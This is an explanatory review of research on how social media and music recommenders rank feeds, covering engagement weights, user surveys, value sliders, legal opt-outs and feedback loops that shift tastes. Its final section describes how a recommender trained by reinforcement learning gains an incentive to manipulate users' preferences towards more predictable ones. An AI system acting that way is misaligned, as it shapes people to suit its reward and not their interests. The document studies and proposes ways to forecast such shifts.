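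Participants also said which values they thought X was amplifying. Their guesses correlated with their own values at 0.03 for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans. Both groups overestimated how well the feed suited them, though Democrats were right that it suited them less well than it suited Republicans. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about surveys that ask people to judge their feeds from memory.

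People also don't always want posts that reflect their values. A nurse who values caring above everything else might open X for the football scores. A feed full of football would look badly matched to her values, even though it was what she came for. This helps explain why Epstein and colleagues found a mismatch overall while Milli's participants slightly preferred their ranked tweets. The studies were also done about a year and a half apart, and both predate the Grok-based ranker that X published in 2026, so neither describes the current feed.

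### The trouble with replies

People follow accounts that share their values, but the ranking pulls the other way. To find out why, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after the extension had copied their feeds. Likes and reposts fitted people's values well, with correlations of 0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts among Democrats, and 0.22 and 0.28 among Republicans. Replies had almost no correlation with people's values (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats).

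Replies made up 6.8% of these interactions, but in Twitter's 2023 code a predicted reply counted as much as 27 likes. The researchers suggest that Democrats more often reply to posts they object to, and that the system learns from those replies and shows them more such posts. If so, a few angry replies would outweigh many likes in determining what these users see.

The explanation is plausible, but the study cannot establish it because users were not randomly assigned to reply more or less. The behavioural data are also sparse, with only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to the same set, it amounts to about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a larger causal test. Posts expressing Republican values also attracted more engagement across the platform, which could tilt the ranking even if Democrats' replies had no effect.

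In the research, which Stanford HAI helped to fund, likes and reposts were the great majority of interactions, and people gave them more often to posts that matched their values. The only exception was that Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with theirs. Stanford HAI's summary goes too far in saying that people engage more with posts they object to than with posts they agree with.

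X did not respond to a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied in a post that it "is no longer true" that the algorithm favours replies. He wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest reason people saw ragebait (posts meant to make them angry), and that X had known this. The month before, X had given the prediction "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which Bier said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

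This supports the researchers' explanation more than it rebuts it, because someone who had run the product named the same cause. The claim that X no longer favours replies is harder to accept. In the August code, the boost of 15 for mutual follows raised the reply weight from 5 to 20, so it appears to be added rather than multiplied. For posts from other accounts, a predicted reply still counted ten times as much as a like. Bier's post, as 404 Media quotes it, gives no data for the drop in ragebait.

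A feed matched to people's values could show them only posts that share those values. Epstein told 404 Media that such "value echo chambers" would be "a very scary and dark reality", but guessed that many people care about seeing a diverse set of posts. When Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people weight the values themselves, their feeds differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones.

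### Opinions about feeds in general

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who used social media for news. In an earlier survey, participants had said they wanted high-quality news, but in a mock feed they had often engaged with posts from sources with low reliability ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites. Participants mostly blamed this mismatch on algorithms that put engagement before quality.

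Kim and colleagues wanted to know how people make sense of this gap, so they excluded four people who showed no sign of it. Their interviews therefore cannot show how common it is. Of the 38 people checked for it during recruitment, 34 had a gap, which suggests it may be common, but these were paid members of an online research panel reacting to a mock feed.

The researchers then asked participants to put together a news feed for an imagined person, partly so that they would feel less pressure to look good. The feeds they made were more reliable than a comparison feed that maximised engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. Participants gave weight to accuracy and diversity, but also kept posts that the imagined person would find entertaining or relevant. This shows what young adults think a good news feed should contain, but not that they would read it, and people may rate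 a feed more generously when they have just made it.

Polls reach far more people, but their questions are much vaguer. In YouGov's 2026 poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

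Heavy users may get used to ranked feeds and learn to like them, as an Italian report on the poll, Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), suggests, or people who already like ranked feeds may use social media more. Age could also explain some of the difference if heavy users are mostly young, because Sky TG24 reports that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. In March 2023, only 38% of under-30s had preferred algorithmic feeds.

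Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When another earlier YouGov poll let people judge each method separately, 76% called chronological display a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic ordering, so many people evidently have no objection to either. People who tell a pollster they prefer chronological order may also be thinking more about control, or about companies they distrust, than about the posts. Milli's participants, who saw the tweets without being asked to choose between methods, rated the algorithmically ranked ones slightly higher overall.

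### What people lose without personalisation

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment in India that tested what happens when a platform stops personalising the feed. The platform, which the paper calls TipTop, resembled TikTok and had about 200 million monthly users. From February to December 2023, some two million randomly chosen users received randomly selected posts, while about six million others kept the usual feed. The users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one, so they had no reason to behave well for a researcher, as survey volunteers might. Kalra analysed about 232,000 active users of the Hindi version.

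Kalra replaced the system's profile of each treated user's tastes with random numbers centred on the average user's profile. These users got something like a typical user's feed rather than a completely random one, so the experiment measures the value of personalizing the feed.

In the first month, people with the random feed spent 35% less time on the platform, a drop of about two and a half hours from nearly seven. They viewed 14% fewer posts, 35 fewer than the control group's average of 247. They spent about a quarter less time per post, which suggests that they were skipping more. Kalra concludes that users value personalisation because it saves them the work of searching. That makes sense on a platform where people largely look for greetings and devotional posts to forward on WhatsApp. A Muslim user who wants a religious greeting for the family has little use for a Hindu one, and with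 a random feed may have to go through many posts to find the right one.

However, time spent is a measure of engagement. If people have an impulsive and a reflective self, as in the model, it may have dropped just because the random posts were less gripping and people left when they had had enough. Kalra's other results make this less likely. If visits had only stopped overrunning, people should have opened the app at least as often as before, because each visit would have been a better use of their time. Instead they logged in less often, and more of them left the platform altogether. The users who had seen the most hostile content beforehand cut their viewing most, by 23%, and reported spending more time on other apps. People also open apps out of habit, so logins are an imperfect guide to considered wishes, but a better one than minutes spent scrolling.

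Personalisation had also protected some people from posts they tended to avoid. Kalra identified toxic posts with an automatic classifier of abusive language, focusing on attacks on India's Muslim minority. The random feed reduced the number of toxic posts people saw by 27% overall. But people who had previously seen the fewest saw about 13 in a month, compared with 10 in the control group, which kept the personalised feed.

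Most critics of engagement ranking propose a much less drastic change than showing people random posts. Northwestern University (2026) reports that in an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users, a feed that limited toxic posts and posts from very frequent posters preserved people's enjoyment of the platform.

### Limits that people set for themselves

People can value a personalised feed and still regret how long they spend on it. The clearest evidence of that regret in this literature is several years old and comes from the screen-time experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, in which people's self-imposed limits cut their use by 16%. When people set a limit, they decide away from the feed how much they want to use it over a whole day or week, and they can later confirm or abandon that decision. Tweet ratings and lists of values don't capture this kind of preference.

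The experiment is good evidence that people struggle with self-control on their phones, but much weaker evidence against recommender systems in particular, because a limit doesn't show which posts were the problem or whether the ranking was. Someone who checks their phone too often may need a limit on a chronological feed as much as on a ranked one.

Kalra's users lost twice that share of their time on one app without choosing to. Some may have been glad to have the two and a half hours back, even if others looked for the same posts elsewhere. Usage data does not show how many belong to each group. According to the trial's registration, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (2023), Kalra planned to ask users about their well-being and what they would pay for a personalised feed. Their answers would measure what personalisation is worth to them more directly than the hours they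 spend.

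## Can a feed be ranked by what users say they value?

To rank a feed by what users say they value, a platform has to use survey answers about a few posts to estimate how users would answer for the rest. It can do this by predicting survey answers alongside clicks and replies.

### Predicting the answers

The platform picks posts at random and asks some of the people who see them a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" It then trains a model on the answers, using data about the post, the user and the user's past engagement. The model can estimate how any user would answer about any post, and the estimate joins the score as an extra term:

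$$S = \sum_a w_a \, p_a + w_s \, s$$

Here $s$ is the predicted chance of a favourable answer and $w_s$ is its weight. In the first section's example, the photo of a friend's dog scored 0.20 and the jab at city dog owners scored 0.53. If the survey model gives the photo a 0.7 chance of a favourable answer from this user and the jab a 0.3 chance, the photo ranks first when $w_s$ is above about 0.83.

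Real models separate posts much less sharply. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts. One platform said the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers was typically about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. If half of all answers are favourable, a well-calibrated model of that quality will give most posts a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of a favourable answer. With predictions of 0.55 for the photo and 0.45 for the jab, $w_s$ would have to exceed 3.3, and a weight that large would also amplify the model's mistakes. These figures are at least two years old, and newer language models may do better.

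A small minority of users gives most of the likes and files most of the reports, whereas a random survey can reach everyone else. But the data only include people who answer, and someone in a hurry or fed up with the app may not. The answers also cover some subjects better than others. Several platforms found that the same model worked differently for, say, cats and politics, so they might need extra surveys on subjects where it did badly.

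Users' answers depend heavily on how a survey question is worded. People at the workshop had often found that users answered quite differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. Five-point scales tend to yield only fours and fives, and "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so YouTube made most of its options superlatives, running from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

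A company can also choose the wording to get the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues say that a platform can experiment until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees claim that the company picked "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Choosing the question this way may have been sensible for finding bad posts, but it is weak evidence that users asked for the change.

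In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time" to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. It is harder to establish whether users are happier with such a feed. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention (people continuing to use the service), but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Even large ranking changes barely change people's overall opinion of a platform. When Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being.

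Survey-trained ranking also takes on whatever preferences people express, which for Milli's Twitter users meant fewer posts from the other political side.

### Waiting to see who comes back

A platform can also test a ranking change for much longer and see whether people keep using the service, without asking them anything. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities knew about such trials. The largest platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. The companies care about results over quarters and years, so they have to extrapolate from short experiments.

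The experts mostly thought that a change that raises activity in a short trial seldom lowers it in a long one, though the size of the effect can differ. An analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix found that in 95% of cases, the decision on whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

Content quality is one of the exceptions. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from its ranking for a randomly chosen group of users. Removing the terms for clickbait and ad farms had the most impact. After a month these users were more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, in a trial described in a 2017 book. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had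 recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.

A likely explanation is that a misleading headline gets a click today but makes the next visit slightly less appealing. Microsoft found something similar when it deliberately gave people worse results on its search engine, Bing. Users put more effort into rewording their searches, which looks like engagement, but gradually came back less often.

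It is hard to say how often this happens. The Netflix comparison stopped at two months. Facebook's reversal came between one month and two years, so a comparison as short as Netflix's might have missed it. Netflix presumably also has less clickbait to demote. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to end trials early when the effects are very large, so the long trials are not a representative sample. The experts suspected that published work exaggerates how often reversals happen, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper.

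Longer trials would still correct some of the errors in ranking by clicks, because they give people time to get fed up and leave. But people can keep using a service that does them little good. In the two-minds model, the user opens the app whenever a visit is worth more than zero. With the numbers in the earlier table, a visit is worth 5 when nothing on the app is moreish and 1 when $p$ is 0.8. The user comes back in both cases, so they look the same in a count of returning users. People also return out of habit, or because their friends and customers are there.

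Teams can also game retention. One of the experts described a team that learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and starts sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up without making anyone better off, and it no longer predicts activity on day 60.

### Sliders for values

Surveys about posts and long trials both leave the platform to decide what to ask or measure. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users set the goal themselves, with a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 basic values. The language model GPT-4o scores every post from 0 to 6 on each value, with 0 for a value that the post doesn't support and 6 for one that it expresses strongly. The user gives each value a weight $w_k$ between −1 and 1. A post with value scores $v_k$ then gets

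$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k \, v_k$$

Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, achievement a weight of −0.5 and everything else a weight of 0. A neighbour's appeal for a hospice, rated 5 for caring and 1 for achievement, scores 4.5. A former colleague's post about winning a sales award, rated 5 for achievement and 0 for caring, scores −2.5. A post with the football results expresses neither value, so it scores 0. With these weights, the nurse from the previous section, who values caring but opened X for the football, would find the results below posts like the hospice appeal. Posts with equal scores stay in X's original order.

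Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognize a feed ranked by their values. In March 2025, 141 American X users completed a 57-question survey of their values. The researchers then re-ranked about 270 posts from each person's "For You" feed by one of that person's top values, and showed the first twenty beside the first twenty in X's order, without labels. Participants picked the feed with more of the value in it 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 89.7% for caring and 47.1%, no better than guessing, for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other people.

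In July 2025, another 250 people set the sliders themselves, watched their feed change, and then had to pick out their own feed from new pairs. They succeeded 63.4% of the time overall, 72.6% if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more than one. Guessing would be right half the time, so if people guessed whenever they didn't notice the difference, they noticed it in about 27% of trials. Participants didn't find 19 sliders significantly harder to use than one, but when they combined several conflicting values, they often could not see what the sliders had done.

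The re-ranked feeds differed from X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two orders using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of posts that appear in the same order in both lists minus the share that appear in opposite order. It averaged 0.06, so about 53% of pairs kept their order. The researchers conclude that X's ranking does not reflect the values that users want to see. But randomly shuffling the posts would also give a tau near zero, so this result does not show that the re-ranked feeds were better. The experiments measured whether people recognised their feeds and how hard the sliders were to use, but not whether anyone would choose such a feed for everyday use.

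People's slider settings correlated only moderately with their survey answers, averaging 0.39 among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. The mismatch may come partly from noise and partly from people like the nurse.

The labels are another weak point. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 people rate the values in 5,211 posts and found that they often disagreed. For example, everyone who rated one post, which said that not all disabilities are visible, thought it expressed concern for all people, but they were divided on whether it expressed humility. A standard GPT model's ratings matched people's ratings even less closely than people's ratings matched each other.

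This seems to conflict with a check by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's labels were closer to the average human rating than a single person's ratings were. But the check used a different measure, the size of the errors, and a model can keep its errors small by giving low scores to most posts, even if it is poor at telling which posts express a value more strongly. The average also hides how much people disagree. Epstein and colleagues got better results by training a model on the ratings and adjusting it to each person with a few example judgements. People agreed with its labels more than with one another's, but every user would have to rate some posts before the sliders worked properly.

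### Instructions in plain language

Few people think of their feed in terms of 19 values. Bonsai, a tool built by El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), lets users of the social network Bluesky describe the feed they want in ordinary sentences. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and a set of rules about what to include and leave out. The tool collects posts from those sources, uses a language model to score each one against the rules, and then ranks the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, with weights the user sets. Users can read and edit the configuration.

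Fifteen Bluesky users, nearly all academics, built 36 feeds and used them for at least a week. Fifteen of the feeds included instructions to exclude something. One participant wanted no mention of the United States, and another wanted colleagues' research posts without their political ones. Blocking an account or muting a keyword is too crude for the second request, because the same people write both kinds of post.

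Seven annotators compared posts from 14 of the feeds with each feed's instructions. They rated 70% of the posts relevant, 16% not relevant, and 7% as posts that the instructions should have excluded. There was no comparison with Bluesky's ordinary feeds, so it is unclear how much better these feeds are. Results from 15 volunteers are also weak evidence about the general public.

The interviews are more informative than the percentages. One participant was relieved to be able to like a post again without worrying about what it would do to the feed. Some of the listeners in Cen and colleagues' music experiment seem to have had the same worry. Other interview participants struggled to put what they wanted into words. One could not define the posts he was tired of, which weren't quite advertisements, and another could not explain her sense of humour to the system. Several wanted to point to examples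 instead, which would bring back some of the behavioural data that Bonsai was designed to avoid.

People can also feel uncomfortable writing down a preference they already hold. One person wanted to see less of a war that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when other people had to live through it. Another said they were always creating an echo chamber anyway, but felt bad writing explicit rules for one. Written instructions may be closer to reflective preferences than clicks are, because people have to decide whether they endorse what they write. They may also leave out wishes that people have good reason to hold but are embarrassed to write down.

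### Who uses the controls?

The large platforms have begun to offer similar tools. In December 2025 Instagram introduced a page called "Your Algorithm", which lists the topics its system has inferred for a user's video feed and lets the user change them. Threads, another Meta app, followed in early 2026 with "Dear Algo", which lets people write a public post asking for more or less of something, then adjusts their feed for three days.

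Few people used earlier controls. Most platforms at the 2024 paper's workshop said that only a few per cent of users touched any ranking control apart from following accounts. Participants doubted that people who don't press a button would write full sentences to an assistant. Prompts help, and one platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find, but the default setting matters more. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts on posts when they had to turn that setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither number can easily be read as the share of people who wanted to hide likes, because many people keep whatever setting they find.

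Users disagree about whether the buttons work. One Bonsai participant repeatedly told Twitter to show less of something but kept seeing it, while another said that tapping "not interested" worked well there. Even rare taps can improve the ranking for everyone. In 2022, Facebook trained a model on taps of the small cross that hides a post, and used it to predict which posts people would dislike. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that people also use such buttons to bury opponents' posts, so some platforms limit how much one user's taps can count.

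### A reminder to go to bed

Some platforms keep the ranking goal unchanged but insert messages that encourage people to use the app less. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment of this kind, run from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. It removed the bonus for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

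Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from the control group. In the treated group, 18.5% saw a bedtime reminder, compared with 2.3% in the control group. During the campaign, the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later, its night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

These are averages over the whole treated group, most of whom never saw a reminder. For people who saw one because of the experiment, Luo and colleagues estimate that night-time use rose by 93%. That percentage is probably too high, because they divided the increase by the average night-time use of all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night that week. People had to be scrolling at night to see a reminder, so their usual night-time use must have been well above that average.

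Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest. When the campaign showed them one and they watched it, the system treated this as evidence of interest and adjusted their feeds. The effect lasted after the bonus ended, and time spent on live broadcasts, which the campaign did not cover, did not change. Both findings are consistent with this explanation.

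The shifts in what the system recommended fit this explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by 1.5% during the campaign and was only 0.6% higher in the following weeks, while the share of games rose by 3.9% and stayed there. Luo and colleagues point out that the categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos gained the most. But the treated users were also watching more at night, when gaming videos may be more popular anyway. The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign backfired, but weaker evidence about the cause.

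In either case, the platform had added a message about sleep to a system that still ranked videos by predicted engagement. If someone watched to the end as a favourite actor told them to go to bed, the system logged a completed view. The campaign could hardly help people get the sleep they wanted on reflection while the ranking counted every extra minute of viewing as a success.

### A legal right to switch profiling off

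Some governments have given users a right to refuse personalised ranking, as the EU did with the Digital Services Act's rule on feeds without profiling (see the first section). Profiling means using personal data to predict someone's interests, so a feed without it need not be chronological. It could, for example, list the most popular posts in the country. The law does not require platforms to make this feed the default.

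A right to a non-profiled feed does little for users if the app doesn't save their choice. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta on this point, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had non-profiled feeds, but these were hard to find, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed when people reopened them. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to save the user's choice. Meta said it would appeal.

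Australia has put the same idea into law. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) announced on 8 September that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. People over 16 could keep personalised recommendations or see only the accounts they follow. On 25 November, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which contains the plan (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*).

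The apps have not changed yet. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the wider duty of care has a 12-month transition, and the communications minister still has to make the rules on which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. The maximum penalty for breaching the duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

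The law does not make chronological feeds the default, although people sometimes describe it that way. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred personalised feeds to be off until users turned them on. The minister, Anika Wells, ruled that out (*Social media laws*, The Nightly). Meta's figures on hidden likes suggest that this decision will affect far more people than the quality of the button will. Research at Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of its ranked feed. A notification that makes everyone choose should lead more people to opt out than a setting in a menu does, but nobody knows how many more.

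Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, welcomed the duty of care but objected that the publicity around it had reduced a broad reform to a switch for turning algorithms off. They argue that algorithms are not the problem in themselves. Evidence from feeds without ranking gives this some support. When Facebook and Instagram put users on roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20% respectively. The ranked feeds had used measures of quality as well as predictions of engagement, and the chronological feeds removed both.

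An all-or-nothing choice also fits badly with what people say they dislike. Milli's participants slightly preferred Twitter's ranked tweets overall and objected mainly to the political ones. Neither of the two feeds on offer in Australia would give them the same recommendations with less anger. But the right to opt out is still useful to people who don't want personalised ranking at all, and it doesn't depend on the platform's guess about what they value.

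How much they gain will depend on how platforms order the posts in the second feed. The Australian plan specifies which accounts that feed must draw on but not how to order their posts, so a company could still rank them by predicted replies. The mismatch between X's ranking and its users' values, described in the previous section, arose entirely among posts from accounts they followed.

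## Do recommendations change the tastes they learn from?

A year of recommendations may change what a user wants, but sliders, surveys and legal opt-outs are all designed as if those wants already exist, for the platform to discover or leave alone. Suppose a listener's music feed goes from half jazz and half folk to nearly all jazz. The ranking may be giving every slot to the genre the listener is slightly more likely to play, though the listener likes both as much as ever. The service may have stopped offering folk, and so stopped collecting evidence of whether the listener enjoys it. Or the listener may have come to prefer jazz. People call all three feedback loops, and each can produce the same log of plays.

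### Greedy ranking with fixed tastes

Suppose the listener plays 55% of the jazz songs and 45% of the folk songs the service offers. If the service fills each of ten slots with the song the listener is most likely to play, all ten will be jazz. It can expect 5.5 plays from ten jazz songs and 5 from five of each, so it drops folk completely to gain half a play on average. The service has judged the listener's taste correctly, and that taste has not changed.

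Whether the listener loses anything depends on what the 55% means. If it is a separate chance for each song, the all-jazz list is slightly better. But if the listener wants jazz on 55% of evenings and folk on the other 45%, the all-jazz list is no use on the folk evenings, while a mixed list always has something suitable. A ranking that scores songs one at a time produces the same list in both cases. A later section covers one remedy, calibration, which matches a list to the proportions in someone's past choices.

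### Evidence that never arrives

The second problem arises when a system retrains on behaviour that its own recommendations have influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this with users whose tastes never change. Each user picks the item $i$ with the highest value of

$$n_i^{-0.8} \, P_i$$

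where $P_i$ is how much the user expects to enjoy the item and $n_i$ is its position in the list. Second place multiplies an item's appeal by 0.57, and third place by 0.42.

A simplified version shows how an early accident can last. Each week a service offers one new jazz album and one new folk album, and lists first the genre the listener has played more often. In the first week, a coin toss decides the order. The listener expects 0.5 from jazz and 0.6 from folk, but the album listed second has its score divided by 1.74. If jazz is listed first, it scores 0.50 and folk scores 0.34, so the listener plays jazz. The listener would have to like folk 1.74 times as much as jazz to choose it from second place. Jazz now has more plays, so the service lists it first again the next week, and the listener keeps choosing it. If folk had been listed first, it would have won by 0.60 to 0.29 every week.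 In both cases the listener plays the genre listed first every week, so the service's guess looks right in the log.

The full simulation had 100 users and ten new items at each step. Chaney and colleagues compared several standard recommenders with an ideal one that was given exact information about what each user would enjoy. To measure how alike two users had become, they divided the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 0.33.

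With recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike, and then the effect faded. With retraining at every step, every recommender except a random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. This effect grew with each round of retraining, without a matching gain in enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment were generally those who had become most like their nearest neighbours.

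The simulated users had to consume one item at every step, so nobody could get bored and leave. They also knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them in advance, which left a recommender little to help with. These assumptions probably make the recommenders look less useful than they are. Reweighting the data to account for what the system had shown may also be a fairly simple remedy. When Chaney and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, users enjoyed their items more and became less alike.

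The bedtime-reminder campaign that raised night-time viewing for weeks is the closest thing to a field test of this process. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had detected a taste people already had. This is more plausible than the idea that one clip of under thirty seconds, in a feed of about 400 videos a day, created a lasting taste. But if the clip led to weeks of related videos, those videos could have created some of the interest, and viewing records cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

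### Tastes that move

To model a change in the taste itself, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give each user a level of interest $\mu$ in each item. The chance of a click is $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, and each showing changes the interest:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \mu_t + \delta & \text{if the user clicks} \\ \mu_t - \delta & \text{if the user does not} \end{cases}$$

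They also analyse a simpler version without chance, $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$, which is easier to follow by hand. An interest of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of a play and an interest of −0.2 gives 45%, so these numbers describe the jazz and folk listener. With $k=0.1$ and $b=0$, repeated showings have this effect:

| Times shown | Chance of playing jazz | Chance of playing folk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
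| 10 | 63% | 37% |
| 20 | 79% | 21% |
| 30 | 97% | 3% |

A service that offered both genres equally would turn a mild leaning into an almost total one. A greedy service that played only jazz would produce the same rise for jazz, but the chance of playing folk would stay at 45% because the listener never heard any. So in this model, variety can put people off things they were lukewarm about.

Jiang and colleagues prove that interest grows more extreme without limit when $k$ is positive and settles down when $k$ is between −2 and 0. If $k$ is −0.1, as might happen when someone tires of a song, an interest of 0.2 falls to about 0.02 after twenty showings. We need data on real people to know which case describes them.

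In their simulation, which used the version with chance, a recommender chose five items from a pool of 100 in each of 5,000 rounds. Every method except random selection soon narrowed to the same five items. Methods given the user's exact interests, or the rate at which they would grow, drove those interests to extremes faster than methods that had to learn by trial and error. Regularly adding new items stopped the runaway growth for random selection and the learning methods, but not for those given exact information.

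The paper also says that interest in every simulated item goes to an extreme, but this is true only of items with a positive $\delta$. About half the items had a negative $\delta$, so a click lowered interest in them, and that interest tends back towards zero.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, treat taste as a direction, so that only the balance between likings matters. If $p$ is the person's taste and $q$ the recommended item, both written as lists of numbers of length 1, then

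$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta \, (p_t \cdot q_t) \, q_t$$

Taste moves towards an item the person likes, because $p_t \cdot q_t$ is then positive, and away from an item the person dislikes. If a person's taste starts at 55 parts jazz to 45 parts folk, the system plays only jazz, and $\eta$ is 0.1, the jazz part grows by a tenth each round. The balance of jazz to folk is then 66 to 34 after five rounds, 76 to 24 after ten and 89 to 11 after twenty.

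Pleasing people is very easy in this model. A service can pick any item a person mildly likes and keep recommending it, and their taste will move towards it. If the service has fewer items than users, this strategy gives people with somewhat different tastes identical ones, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. They suggest trying to keep preferences roughly where they started instead. Alternating genres would do this for the jazz and folk listener, whose balance returns to 55 to 45 after every second round. For larger collections, Dean and Morgenstern show how to calculate how often to draw each item at random. The method requires suitable items around the person's taste and assumes that people become less impressionable over time.

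People may also resist a recommender's influence on their tastes. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, a 2025 modelling paper, extends earlier models in which users consume whatever the platform offers. In its model, users sometimes ignore a recommendation on purpose, and with the right rule for doing so they can avoid being drawn towards the platform's position. Some real people behave a little like this, such as the music listeners who skipped songs to train their player.

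A recommender can also fail by changing tastes too little. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* describes a simulation in which people tire of things and can learn to like new ones. The system repeated a good item until users were sick of it. It showed a weaker item just often enough to confirm that users liked it less, which was too rarely for them to learn to like it. Users would have enjoyed the good item again after a break, but the system never detected this.

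### Why predictable users pay

None of these models assumes a system designed to change people's tastes. But training a system to maximise engagement over many rounds, usually by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward), creates an incentive to change them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content for them, or the people who hold them may choose more predictably.

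Suppose a user chooses between one item worth 1 to them and another worth 0. The standard formula for noisy choice gives a probability of $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+1)$ of picking the better one, where a higher $\beta$ means a more predictable user. Carroll and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 around one taste and 4 around another, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.98. If the system could move a user from the first taste to the second, it would gain 0.25 a round from then on. If the move takes five rounds of less appealing recommendations, each worth 0.5 instead of 0.73, the system loses about 1.2 during the move and recovers it in under five further rounds. A system whose training counts ten or more rounds will therefore make the move, even if nobody at the company has thought about changing anyone's taste. It will never do so if its training counts only the next choice.

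Carroll and colleagues propose forecasting such shifts before a recommender goes live. They train a neural network on records of what a service offered and what people chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and an assumed rule for how people choose turns these into a prediction of the next click. They then show the simulated user a new recommender's suggestions, add each predicted choice to the history, and repeat. After enough rounds, they have an estimate of what the user would come to like.

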